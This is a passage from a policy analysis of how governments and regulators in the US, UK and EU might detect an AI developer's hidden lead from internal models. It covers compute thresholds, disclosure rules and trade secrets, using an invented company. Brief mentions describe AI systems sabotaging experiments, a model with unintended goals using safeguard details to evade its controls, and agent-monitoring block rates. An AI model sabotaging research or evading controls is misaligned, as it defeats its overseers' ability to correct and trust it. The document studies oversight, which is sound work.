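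The American institute is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press story. Its last permanent director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. An institute can brief officials without publishing anything, but one with so few resources will struggle to test every model thoroughly or to keep people who can interpret surprising results.

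It is less certain whom the institute now reports to. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which relies on two unnamed former government officials, officials at the institute were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that displease the industry. Others expect closer ties to the president to bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. Reporting directly to the White House would help the government learn of a hidden lead sooner, but Congress and the public would be less likely to learn what the testers found.

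### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added the intelligence agencies to this arrangement. The main concern was cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws that spring, and officials wanted time to protect government systems from such models. As set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process has four steps:

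1. Agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They use it to set a threshold.
2. A developer can approach the government to find out whether a model it is developing exceeds the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model."
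3. The developer can then give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners." The government must protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

A further clause bars officials from using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or clearance for new models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI," after the agency that approves medicines, but the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance. That draft allowed 90 days of access, compared with 30 in the final version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government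 access to frontier models*.

The companies therefore keep control over releases. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* stresses that the government cannot veto a launch and developers still choose the release date. Levi and colleagues find no penalties for declining to take part, but think companies that decline may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, federal help with cybersecurity or trusted-partner status. Such incentives would have little effect on a laboratory that relies on investors' money and wants to keep its best model to itself.

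On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the newly launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer because it could not easily separate foreigners from Americans. RUSI takes the episode as a reminder that Washington can require what it asks companies to offer voluntarily. However, Lutnick could only restrict the models because he knew they existed.

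The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, which leaves out many possible leads. A Larkfield model that designed excellent experiments but was mediocre at breaking into computers might never qualify. The threshold is also secret. Any company can work out whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, but it has to ask whether it has passed a classified score. Asking reveals the model, so a company that wants secrecy has a good reason not to ask.

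### The framework nobody outside can read

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to complete the benchmark and design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it, but gave no details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also would not publish the unclassified framework or say when companies would start to use it.

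The White House framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. CBS mentions only one participant, OpenAI, whose involvement became public because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to talk about it. He said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive." According to CBS, it was also unclear whether companies were disclosing new breakthroughs to the reviewers.

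In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). But the order gives the agency no power to obtain a model from a company that refuses.

Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls, under which the government has long published technical limits, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods secret. With a public limit on computing power or capability, AI developers could likewise know when to expect a review. Although she does not press the point, her proposal would also sometimes allow outsiders to work out that a company ought to have submitted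 a model, and ask whether it had.

### Models that no one plans to release

The 30 days of access end on the date a company plans to give the model to trusted partners. Suppose Larkfield's researchers start using a new model on April 1 and the company plans to share it with partners on November 1. If Larkfield offers the full 30 days, officials first get the model on October 2, after 184 days of internal use. If Larkfield never plans to share the model, the 30-day window never opens because there is no date to count back from.

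Two features of the American arrangements reduce this problem. The order lets a company consult the government about a model "under development" and doesn't mention a release date, so a cooperative Larkfield could reveal its model in April. If NIST's count includes models that were never released, CAISI's agreements have also sometimes covered more than a release-based rule would require. But both depend on the company choosing to cooperate, and a company has the least reason to disclose the model that gives it the greatest secret advantage.

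Executive Order 14110 would have treated the two versions of Larkfield's plan alike if the model was large enough. Officials could then have tested the model after it was reported, because they would have known what to ask for. At present, they can examine a model in great detail once a company brings it to them, but they have no list of the models that companies have kept back.

In October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Like the incident reports that Europe and the states require, these reports would reveal an internal model only if something went wrong.

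### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Events in September 2026 showed how much Britain's knowledge of new models depends on Washington and the AI companies. On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without giving AISI a chance to test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

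On September 24 Politico reported a wider restriction. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior US official, who said the aim was to make sure American systems are secure before partners receive the models and called this "our policy with every new frontier model." A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Both companies declined to comment.

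The restriction may not have lasted long. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
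|---|---|
| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, on the record; Anthropic's announcement limited the model to US organizations |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI's director, on the record |
| The White House asked for US tests to come first | Unnamed sources in Politico, and an unnamed British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Not confirmed; Politico reported that the company "appears" to have agreed |
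| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph; no immediate response from the White House or the companies |
| AISI is testing the latest models | Britain's AI minister, on the record, with one model named |

Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, which is consistent with a government request but does not acknowledge one. The case of Astra does not disprove the reported policy, because OpenAI had submitted that model for the American review and AISI could have tested it afterwards. Narayan's example is less reassuring because Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. Narayan did not specify whether AISI had since received Mythos 5.1.

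Whatever the exact sequence, organizations in the United States could for a time use an advanced model that Britain's official testers had not examined. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but its money and expertise were no help without access to the model. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

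RUSI observes that the European Union has stronger legal powers because the AI Office can require access to a model under published law, whereas the American review uses a threshold that outsiders cannot see. But those powers would not have settled the matter, because a model offered only to American organizations resembles Larkfield's purely Californian one, which lies outside the AI Act. Unlike AISI, the AI Office also has difficulty getting access from laboratories, which RUSI finds reluctant because the office is a regulator that can act on what it learns.

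The United States could defend a policy of testing first by arguing that if a new model can find flaws in government networks, fewer people should have it while the government repairs them. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the British government would not yet have the warning that Washington had received. A 30-day delay would do only modest harm if the allies then got the model. If the company never released the model and Washington kept the results classified, the allies might not learn that either the model or the warning existed.

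## Why reports about danger say little about methods

A company could obey every disclosure rule in California, New York, Illinois and the EU and still hide a large lead, because most of these rules concern danger. Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it could do, such as help someone make a nerve agent. But to find a lead, an official has to compare similar facts about at least two companies, and a company can describe its own risks honestly without providing any of those facts.

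### Danger and advantage

Suppose Larkfield has an internal model that designs computer chips and proves theorems far better than any other. In tests it poses no more catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, than public models do. Larkfield could truthfully report to California that its catastrophic risk has not changed. The model might still be worth billions, and the chips it designs might extend Larkfield's lead.

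When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, according to Delaney and Acharya, but the public would not get that model for months. Mathematical skill is not one of the listed harms, so it would not by itself belong in a risk report. Conversely, a developer with careless security would have a lot to report even if its methods were a year old and gave it no lead.

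Safeguards weaken the connection further. Under the guide by Delaney and colleagues, a company can argue that a model is safe because it has no opportunity to do harm, however capable it is. If Larkfield greatly improved both its model and its security in the same month, its conclusion about the risk might stay the same.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a gap of this kind. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and that a company at that stage could already be pulling away from its competitors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also points out that the report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the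 stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of that model since late February.

A risk report can still reveal a jump in capability, because dangerous skills tend to improve along with useful ones. A model that is much better at programming will probably also be better at breaking into computers. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its unreleased Mythos model, which showed a significant leap in cyber capabilities. Any government could tell from those results that Anthropic had made rapid progress in at least one field, but not how.

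The EU's Code of Practice covers research ability more directly than the state laws do. According to Delaney and colleagues, its list of sources of systemic risk includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development," so signatories have to consider whether a model could do research even if it can't help with weapons. But they consider this ability as a possible source of harm, not as a competitive advantage.

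### Effective compute

Compute thresholds can miss a lead too, because a company with a better method needs less compute. The advantage does show up in effective compute:

E = m × C

where E is effective compute, C is training compute and m is an efficiency multiplier. The multiplier compares a company's method with a reference method, such as the best published one on a chosen date. To find it, one divides the compute that the reference method needs to reach a certain test score by the compute that the company's method needs to reach the same score.

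Suppose Larkfield has secretly found a method ten times as efficient as the reference method and uses it to train a new model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The model's effective compute is 10 × 5 × 10²⁵, or 5 × 10²⁶. Northgate, an invented competitor that uses the reference method, needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train an equally capable model.

| | Larkfield | Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
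| Efficiency multiplier | 10 | 1 |
| Effective compute | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| EU threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵) | Above | Above |
| California, New York and Illinois threshold (10²⁶) | Below | Above |

If both companies sell their models in the Union, the AI Act presumes that both models pose systemic risk. Under the laws of the three American states, only Northgate's model counts as a frontier model. If Northgate's revenue is high enough, it must send the states summaries about internal use, while Larkfield doesn't have to send them anything unless it has also trained, or started to train, a larger model. A method needs a multiplier of at least 5 to bring this level of capability below the American threshold, and at least 50 to bring it below the European one. A company with a better secret method may therefore have to file fewer reports.

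A rich company would probably use its method to train a stronger model instead of a cheaper one. If Larkfield also used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, it would reach an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁷ and would have to file the same reports as Northgate. An official who looked only at training compute would see no difference between the two companies.

How much time a tenfold advantage is worth depends on how fast everyone else improves. If training becomes more efficient by a factor of g each year, a tenfold gain takes

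t = log 10 / log g

years. That is about 3.3 years if g is 2, and about 1.3 years if g is 6, the two ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Larkfield's secret could be worth anything from 15 to 40 months of ordinary progress, even if an official knew the multiplier exactly. The uncertainty grows with time, since three years at these rates would bring a total gain of either 8 times or 216 times.

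Such estimates are hard to narrow, partly because a method's multiplier can vary with the size of the run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between transformers, the design behind most current language models, and an older design, the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Larkfield's run of 5 × 10²⁵ is more than a billion times larger than either, so small experiments might badly underestimate its method's multiplier.

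Chan and colleagues also warn that a measure of how little compute models need to reach a given score does not show the highest score they could reach. If Larkfield's method solved problems that the reference method could not solve at any size, no finite multiplier would describe the gain.

### From test scores back to methods

An official might try to work backwards. From public models, officials could estimate how much compute the reference method needs for each test score. If Larkfield reports 5 × 10²⁵ operations and its model scores as well as a reference model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, the implied multiplier is 10. At least four explanations fit these numbers:

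- Better data. Larkfield paid thousands of specialists to write worked solutions and removed most of the low-quality text from its collection. The training method itself is ordinary.
- Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Larkfield secretly trained a large model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and had it teach the smaller one. The reported figure covers only the smaller model's own training.
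- Inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer questions. Larkfield let its model work a hundred times longer on each test question than the reference models did.
- A new technique. Larkfield invented a way of training that extracts as much from each operation as the reference method does from ten.

The explanations have very different consequences. If the explanation is data, Northgate could buy similar data, given money and time. If it is longer thinking time, Northgate could give its own model the same almost immediately, provided it had enough chips. A new technique would also improve Larkfield's next model, possibly by even more at a larger scale. If the explanation is distillation, the official has been studying the wrong model, because Larkfield's real lead lies in a stronger model it hasn't released.

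The causes can also combine. Better data might contribute a factor of 2, longer thinking 2.5 and a new technique 2, which multiply to a tenfold gain. The official knows the total gain but not how much each cause contributed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their proposed measure of compute efficiency, which does not separate better algorithms from better data or from the effects of larger training runs.

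Officials can rule out some explanations by gathering more information. They can give both models the same amount of computing for each question, which removes the effect of longer thinking. They can also ask whether one model learned from another. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose this, including whether an internal model and a public one belong to the same family, because it helps outsiders trace which models influence later ones.

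Separating the effect of data from the effect of technique is more expensive. Larkfield could train one small model with its secret method on ordinary data and another with an ordinary method on its special data, then compare them. Chan and colleagues note that accurate estimates could require companies to train models they would never use. A company that discovered a tenfold improvement has probably run some of these experiments already, so an official could request the results. But the official would have to know which experiments to ask for, and the results from small models might not hold for large ones.

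Test scores can also fail as a starting point, because strong models reach the top of the scale. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's own cyber evaluations. If Larkfield's model scores 99 percent and Northgate's scores 98 percent, Larkfield's actual advantage could be tiny or enormous.

Even assessors with inside access have struggled to interpret the evidence. METR wrote of its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic that much of the material Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. An official with only a compute figure and a set of test scores would have far less evidence to interpret.

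### Know-how that nobody writes down

Even if Larkfield completed all the documentation that the EU's Annex XI requires, another laboratory might fail to repeat its results. Part of what a good research team knows is tacit, meaning its members can use it but cannot fully put it into words.

Large training runs depend on such knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring them as particularly tricky, with rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Suppose the model's error rate suddenly rises on the fortieth day of a run. A Larkfield engineer looks at the graph, decides the problem will not correct itself, and restarts the run from the previous day's copy with smaller adjustments at each step. The company's records will show when she restarted the run and which settings she changed, but they may not show what she recognized in the graph, which she might find hard to explain. A reader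 of the records would know what worked that day but not what to do when the next run fails slightly differently.

Some of the missing knowledge is easy to write down, but the required documents leave it out. If Larkfield tried 200 ways of selecting data before it found a good one, a description of the final method would omit the 199 failures. Knowing about them would save Northgate a lot of work. Researchers also develop a sense of which experiments are worth running, which may be the hardest part for a competitor to copy.

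Automation could make this knowledge easier or harder to examine. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, so people can audit their work more easily than equivalent human work. They also cite a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If Larkfield trained a model on its private record of successes and failures, some of its researchers' judgment might end up in the model's weights, where nobody could read it as text.

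An official who has complete documents may therefore think that a lead is easier to copy than it is. For the same reason, a leaked filing would not necessarily give a competitor the whole method. Staff lists might usefully supplement the documents. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the number and seniority of AI researchers at each company, some of which outsiders can already learn from sites such as LinkedIn. If five engineers who have run Larkfield's largest training jobs move to Northgate, some of the lead may move with them. But Chan and colleagues also caution that it is hard to credit research results to individuals, especially when people work closely together.

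### Signs of faster research

Officials who cannot identify a company's methods might still be able to see that its research is speeding up. Observers disagree about how much AI contributes to this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some who expect full automation and others who regard AI as one more software tool for researchers.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that could help to settle this. Some come from experiments or staff surveys, and others from a company's operations and accounts. For confidential reporting to governments, they consider four especially promising:

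- how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run;
- how often AI systems try to subvert research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment;
- how a company divides its compute among different activities;
- what percentage of its research spending goes to compute.

They suggest that governments might collect these figures as industry-wide totals to protect sensitive information. Totals would help officials follow the general pace of automation, but not identify a company that was far ahead. If Larkfield's agents did 80 percent of its research and those of three equally large competitors each did 20 percent of theirs, the industry average would be 35 percent.

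The disclosure list by Charnock and colleagues applies to individual companies. About half of it concerns safeguards and governance, such as who may use internal models and what those models may not do. The other half would reveal a good deal about a lead:

| Subject | What the company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Relation to public models | Whether internal models are fine-tuned or distilled versions, or belong to the same family |
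| Research ability | Scores on a few public tests, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro |
| Compute | Share of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models, averaged over the past month |
| Capability gap | Broad differences from public models in relevant fields |
| Tasks | Kinds of work, such as coding, research or producing training data |
| Autonomy | Whether models usually work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days |
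| Human review | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how |

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if they changed their use of internal models significantly. If the full list is too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four questions, which cover the capability gap, the share of training changes that experts review, safeguards, and the behavior that companies monitor. These questions omit compute and the length of unsupervised work, so an official could see that a model was unusually capable but would learn much less about how it was accelerating research. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, which would help to date a hidden lead, but decided it was less important.

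The share of compute that goes to internal models is attractive because companies can measure it in operations, chip-hours or tokens. Charnock and colleagues argue that it would help outsiders predict capabilities, since a model with more computing time can perform far better than its training compute suggests. But the share can mislead without the total. If internal models' share of Larkfield's internal inference rose from 20 percent in March to 40 percent in June while the total halved, those models would be using the same amount of compute, even though their share had doubled.

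Compute's share of research spending has a similar weakness. If Larkfield spends €3 billion on compute and €1 billion on researchers, the share is 75 percent. If the same chips became a third more expensive, the share would rise to 80 percent without any additional automation.

Autonomy is closer to what an official wants to know, because a company whose models can work for days without help can run many projects at once. Chan and colleagues would also have companies list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. But long unsupervised work can indicate either a capable model or a careless company. To tell these apart, officials could ask what proportion of AI-generated work turns out to have defects, which is another of the proposed metrics. If Larkfield's agents work alone for days and reviewers find few serious mistakes, the company probably has a lead in this area.

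Measured research speed-up would be the most direct indicator, but the easy ways of measuring it are unreliable. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic staff reported a mean fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview. By October the staff's estimate for METR was about 12 times, but the two figures may not have come from the same questions or the same people, so they don't show that AI assistance had become three times as valuable. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticized the company's survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

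A controlled experiment would provide better evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to mixed teams. They warn that recruiting experts and running all the comparisons would be expensive, and that results would vary with participants' skill.

Even an accurate figure for productivity on some tasks does not give the speed of research as a whole. The part of the work that AI does not accelerate sets a limit, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

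1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If Larkfield's researchers do 80 percent of their work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, their research as a whole becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/12), or 3.75 times as fast. The Decoder applies the same law to Anthropic and reports that human review of code has become the company's bottleneck. This may partly explain why staff felt 12 times as productive while METR found that benchmark scores were improving only 1.9 times as fast.

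An increase in the amount of code a company produces, such as the eightfold increase Anthropic reported, is also difficult to interpret. Thomas Kwa, who notes that others at METR disagree with his modeling, considers a case in which coding used to take half of researchers' time and each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, the other work would fill all their time, so they could complete at most twice as many projects and produce at most twice as much code.

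An eightfold increase does not fit that simple model. AI may also speed up the other work, in which case research may have accelerated a great deal. Or engineers may now write code for ideas they once would have thought not worth testing, in which case research may have accelerated much less than the amount of code has grown. An official who received only the eightfold figure could not tell which explanation was right.

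### Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for 2026

Anthropic has published more of these indicators than the law requires. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented data on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure of AI's share of research uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement.

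By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads," the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 percent was at AL3, where the model may do large portions of a task but only under close human direction.

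Anthropic derived all these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that AI systems may be poor judges of AI-generated work.

This kind of percentage also depends on what the total includes. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the fraction of work done by AI is a relatively useless measure because having AI changes which work a company does. Suppose Larkfield has 100 research tasks and AI leads one of them. Larkfield then adds 34 small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, and AI leads them all. If each task counts equally, AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 percent, although people still lead the same 99 tasks.

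The oversight figures give a better idea of scale. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The EU's Model Report does not require this kind of number. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. The number of agents is useful to an official looking for a lead, but it would be more useful alongside the compute each agent used and the quality of its work.

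Mint reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research driven by AI. A company with ten times as many chips could report the same percentages. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies agree to slow down, so a future fall in automation might reflect a policy decision rather than a loss of ability.

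Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI published an update on automating research in early September. In that post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI claimed that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern." It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention.

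Nobody can tell from these announcements which company is ahead, because Anthropic reported a share of its work, while OpenAI described the kind of task its system can do. OpenAI's intern might count as AL3 or AL4 on Anthropic's scale, depending on how closely people direct it, and OpenAI's definition does not indicate how much of the company's research the intern carries out. Anthropic has suggested that other laboratories publish comparable measurements regularly. A government could make the comparison more useful by setting the definitions itself and requiring every large developer to report for the same month.

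Officials would also have to decide which values should concern them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues do not give a clear cutoff for excessive automation. It describes their measures of automation, including compute efficiency and staff views, as lagging proxies. The delay can be a problem when officials want to know whether a company has a lead. If Larkfield adopts its tenfold method in January but the gain first appears in an annual efficiency figure in December, officials will learn of the advantage after its researchers have used it for almost a year.

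## Trade secrets and the checking of company reports

Even if a law required Larkfield to report exactly the right facts, most officials might never see them, and perhaps nobody would check them. A company can publish a false report on its website or submit an accurate filing that only three people in Sacramento may read. Confidentiality rules determine who sees a disclosure, but officials can find out whether it is true only if someone outside the company can examine the evidence behind it.

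### Redactions in public documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets companies redact the documents it requires them to publish, but only when necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Companies must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years.

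Suppose Larkfield's transparency report discusses a risk that comes from its secret method for selecting data. Larkfield could delete the passage and explain that it had withheld details of a training method to protect a trade secret. Competitors would at least learn that Larkfield had a method worth hiding. But the law doesn't require Larkfield to send the full version to any official, so nobody would routinely check whether the deleted passage contained a trade secret.

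Martinez (2025) points out in a law review post that the right to redact applies only to published documents. She is concerned about developers that license confidential information from other companies under non-disclosure agreements. SB 53 gives these developers no express right to remove that information from what they send to the state. This should help officials looking for a hidden lead, but less than it seems to, because a company has no need to redact a summary if it can choose what to put in it.

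### Who can share confidential filings

In California, incident reports, assessments of internal-use risk, and reports from employees are exempt from public records requests. The Legislature justified this by finding that the documents could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets in that finding.

Under the rule on sharing, the emergency office or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before passing an incident report or an employee's report to other state or federal officials. Kwon and Casper describe the power to share as covering reports in general, but the rule does not mention internal-use summaries. It also does not name foreign governments as recipients, so Britain could not count on California to tell it about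 even a serious incident at Larkfield.

The European Union's *Article 78* requires everyone involved in applying the AI Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists these alongside other interests, such as national security and "the effective implementation of this Regulation." An official who handles Larkfield's file therefore has to protect its secrets while still applying the Act effectively.

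A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that in practice this balance favors companies, because officials have to meet a standard of strict necessity that the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality. The criticism is partly right, since the Act lets authorities request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and Larkfield's lawyers could dispute every item in a request for its training code. But Article 78 mainly concerns how officials treat information once they have it. It does not give companies a general right to refuse requests, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

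Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. A British official could learn about Larkfield's model from the Commission, but only after Britain and the EU had made such an agreement.

### The case for secrecy

The commercial argument for secrecy is that a disclosure can help competitors even if it contains no technical detail. Charnock and colleagues note that competitors could learn of a new training run well before release from information about compute and model families, and could get ideas for entirely new uses of AI from information about internal use. Rivals could also copy a shift toward internal use if it became public, which would speed up the race that officials were trying to follow.

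Theft is the other main concern. Kwon and Casper expect foreign governments to treat companies' internal models as intelligence targets, since those models may be more capable than any on sale. Protecting them properly could require computers isolated from the internet, strict limits on staff access, hardware that keeps the model weights from leaving, and monitoring for disloyal insiders. These measures cost money and slow work down, so competition discourages companies from adopting them.

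An agency that collected details from every leading developer would need similar protection. A spy who broke into Larkfield would learn only about Larkfield, but the agency's files might show which of five companies was most worth attacking. Details of safeguards are also sensitive because, according to Charnock and colleagues, a model with goals its developer did not intend could use those details to evade its controls.

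Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can reserve the details for regulators and trusted third parties, and can also delay publication. For example, a company could tell regulators immediately whether an internal model is a version of a public one, and tell everyone else a little later. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine already check companies while protecting their secrets, but acknowledge that doing the same for AI would need secure buildings, qualified staff and careful procedures.

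Giving the details to a regulator and a summary to the public works well for most of the facts that would reveal a lead. Competitors could not build Larkfield's model from knowing when its staff began using it or what share of research it does, so there is little reason to keep such facts from a regulator. The case for protecting the data-selection method is stronger, because a competitor might be able to copy it from a description. However, voters who see only a summary have to trust that the regulator read and understood the details.

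Charnock and colleagues concede that no arrangement can remove the risk that regulators will find a company's practices concerning. That risk may give Larkfield a reason to prefer secrecy, but it hardly justifies the government in allowing secrecy.

### Knowing what to ask for

Normally an agency establishes that a law covers an activity, demands information about it, judges whether the company complies, and then enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that purely internal models disrupt this process at the first step. To show that the law covers a model, the agency needs facts such as the model's training compute, capabilities and uses, but it cannot compel the company to provide them until it has shown that the law applies.

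Their clearest example is the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which relies on officials' requests. Under that bill, a company could use a very capable internal model for years without taking part in the evaluation program. Officials would probably not find out unless an employee told them or the company released the model.

New York's registration rule, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), solves part of this problem by giving officials a list of companies to question. Kwon and Casper point out that officials will not have a list of those companies' internal models. If Larkfield registers in January 2027 and starts using a secret model in March, its statement could remain accurate until the renewal in January 2029, unless the office uses its power to ask for more information.

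The EU's notice of a large training run goes further because it concerns a particular model and the company must send it without being asked. An official who reads Larkfield's notice knows what to ask about. But Kwon and Casper's problem still arises if Larkfield decides that the rules do not apply because it will never sell the model in the EU. Larkfield would then send nothing, and officials could not distinguish it from a company that had no such model.

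Officials can also ask every likely developer a general question. In August 2026 the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies at once. It could ask each large developer to list every model it had trained with more than 10²⁵ operations since January, whether released or not. The Office would only need to know which companies could afford such a run, which is much easier to find out than which models they have. But an Article 91 request must concern compliance with the model rules, so Larkfield could refuse to discuss a model it considered outside them.

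Kwon and Casper's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. An agency needs a list of likely developers and a legal right to ask all of them about unreleased models, but it does not have to know that a particular model exists. SB 53 does not provide such a list or such a right.

Another solution would be to make the duty to report begin at a measurable amount of internal use. Kwon and Casper mention a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total number of operations a model has performed while working. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about 2 × N operations for each token it produces, where N is its number of parameters. For Larkfield's model of 400 billion parameters, that is 8 × 10¹¹. Suppose a law required a report once a model had performed 10²⁴ operations inside the company. Larkfield's model would get there after

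10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹¹) = 1.25 × 10¹²

tokens. If Larkfield ran 10,000 copies that each produced 50 tokens a second, it would reach the limit in about 29 days. With 1,000 copies it would take about 289 days. Larkfield would thus have to report sooner if it relied on the model more heavily.

Kwon and Casper warn that a compute limit might not track risk closely. They also consider a duty that depends on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work. That duty would be better targeted, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the work. The compute limit seems preferable for detecting hidden leads, because an outsider could check it against records of chip use.

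### Penalties for false statements

SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If Larkfield put the chance of discovery at 5 percent, it would expect to lose

0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

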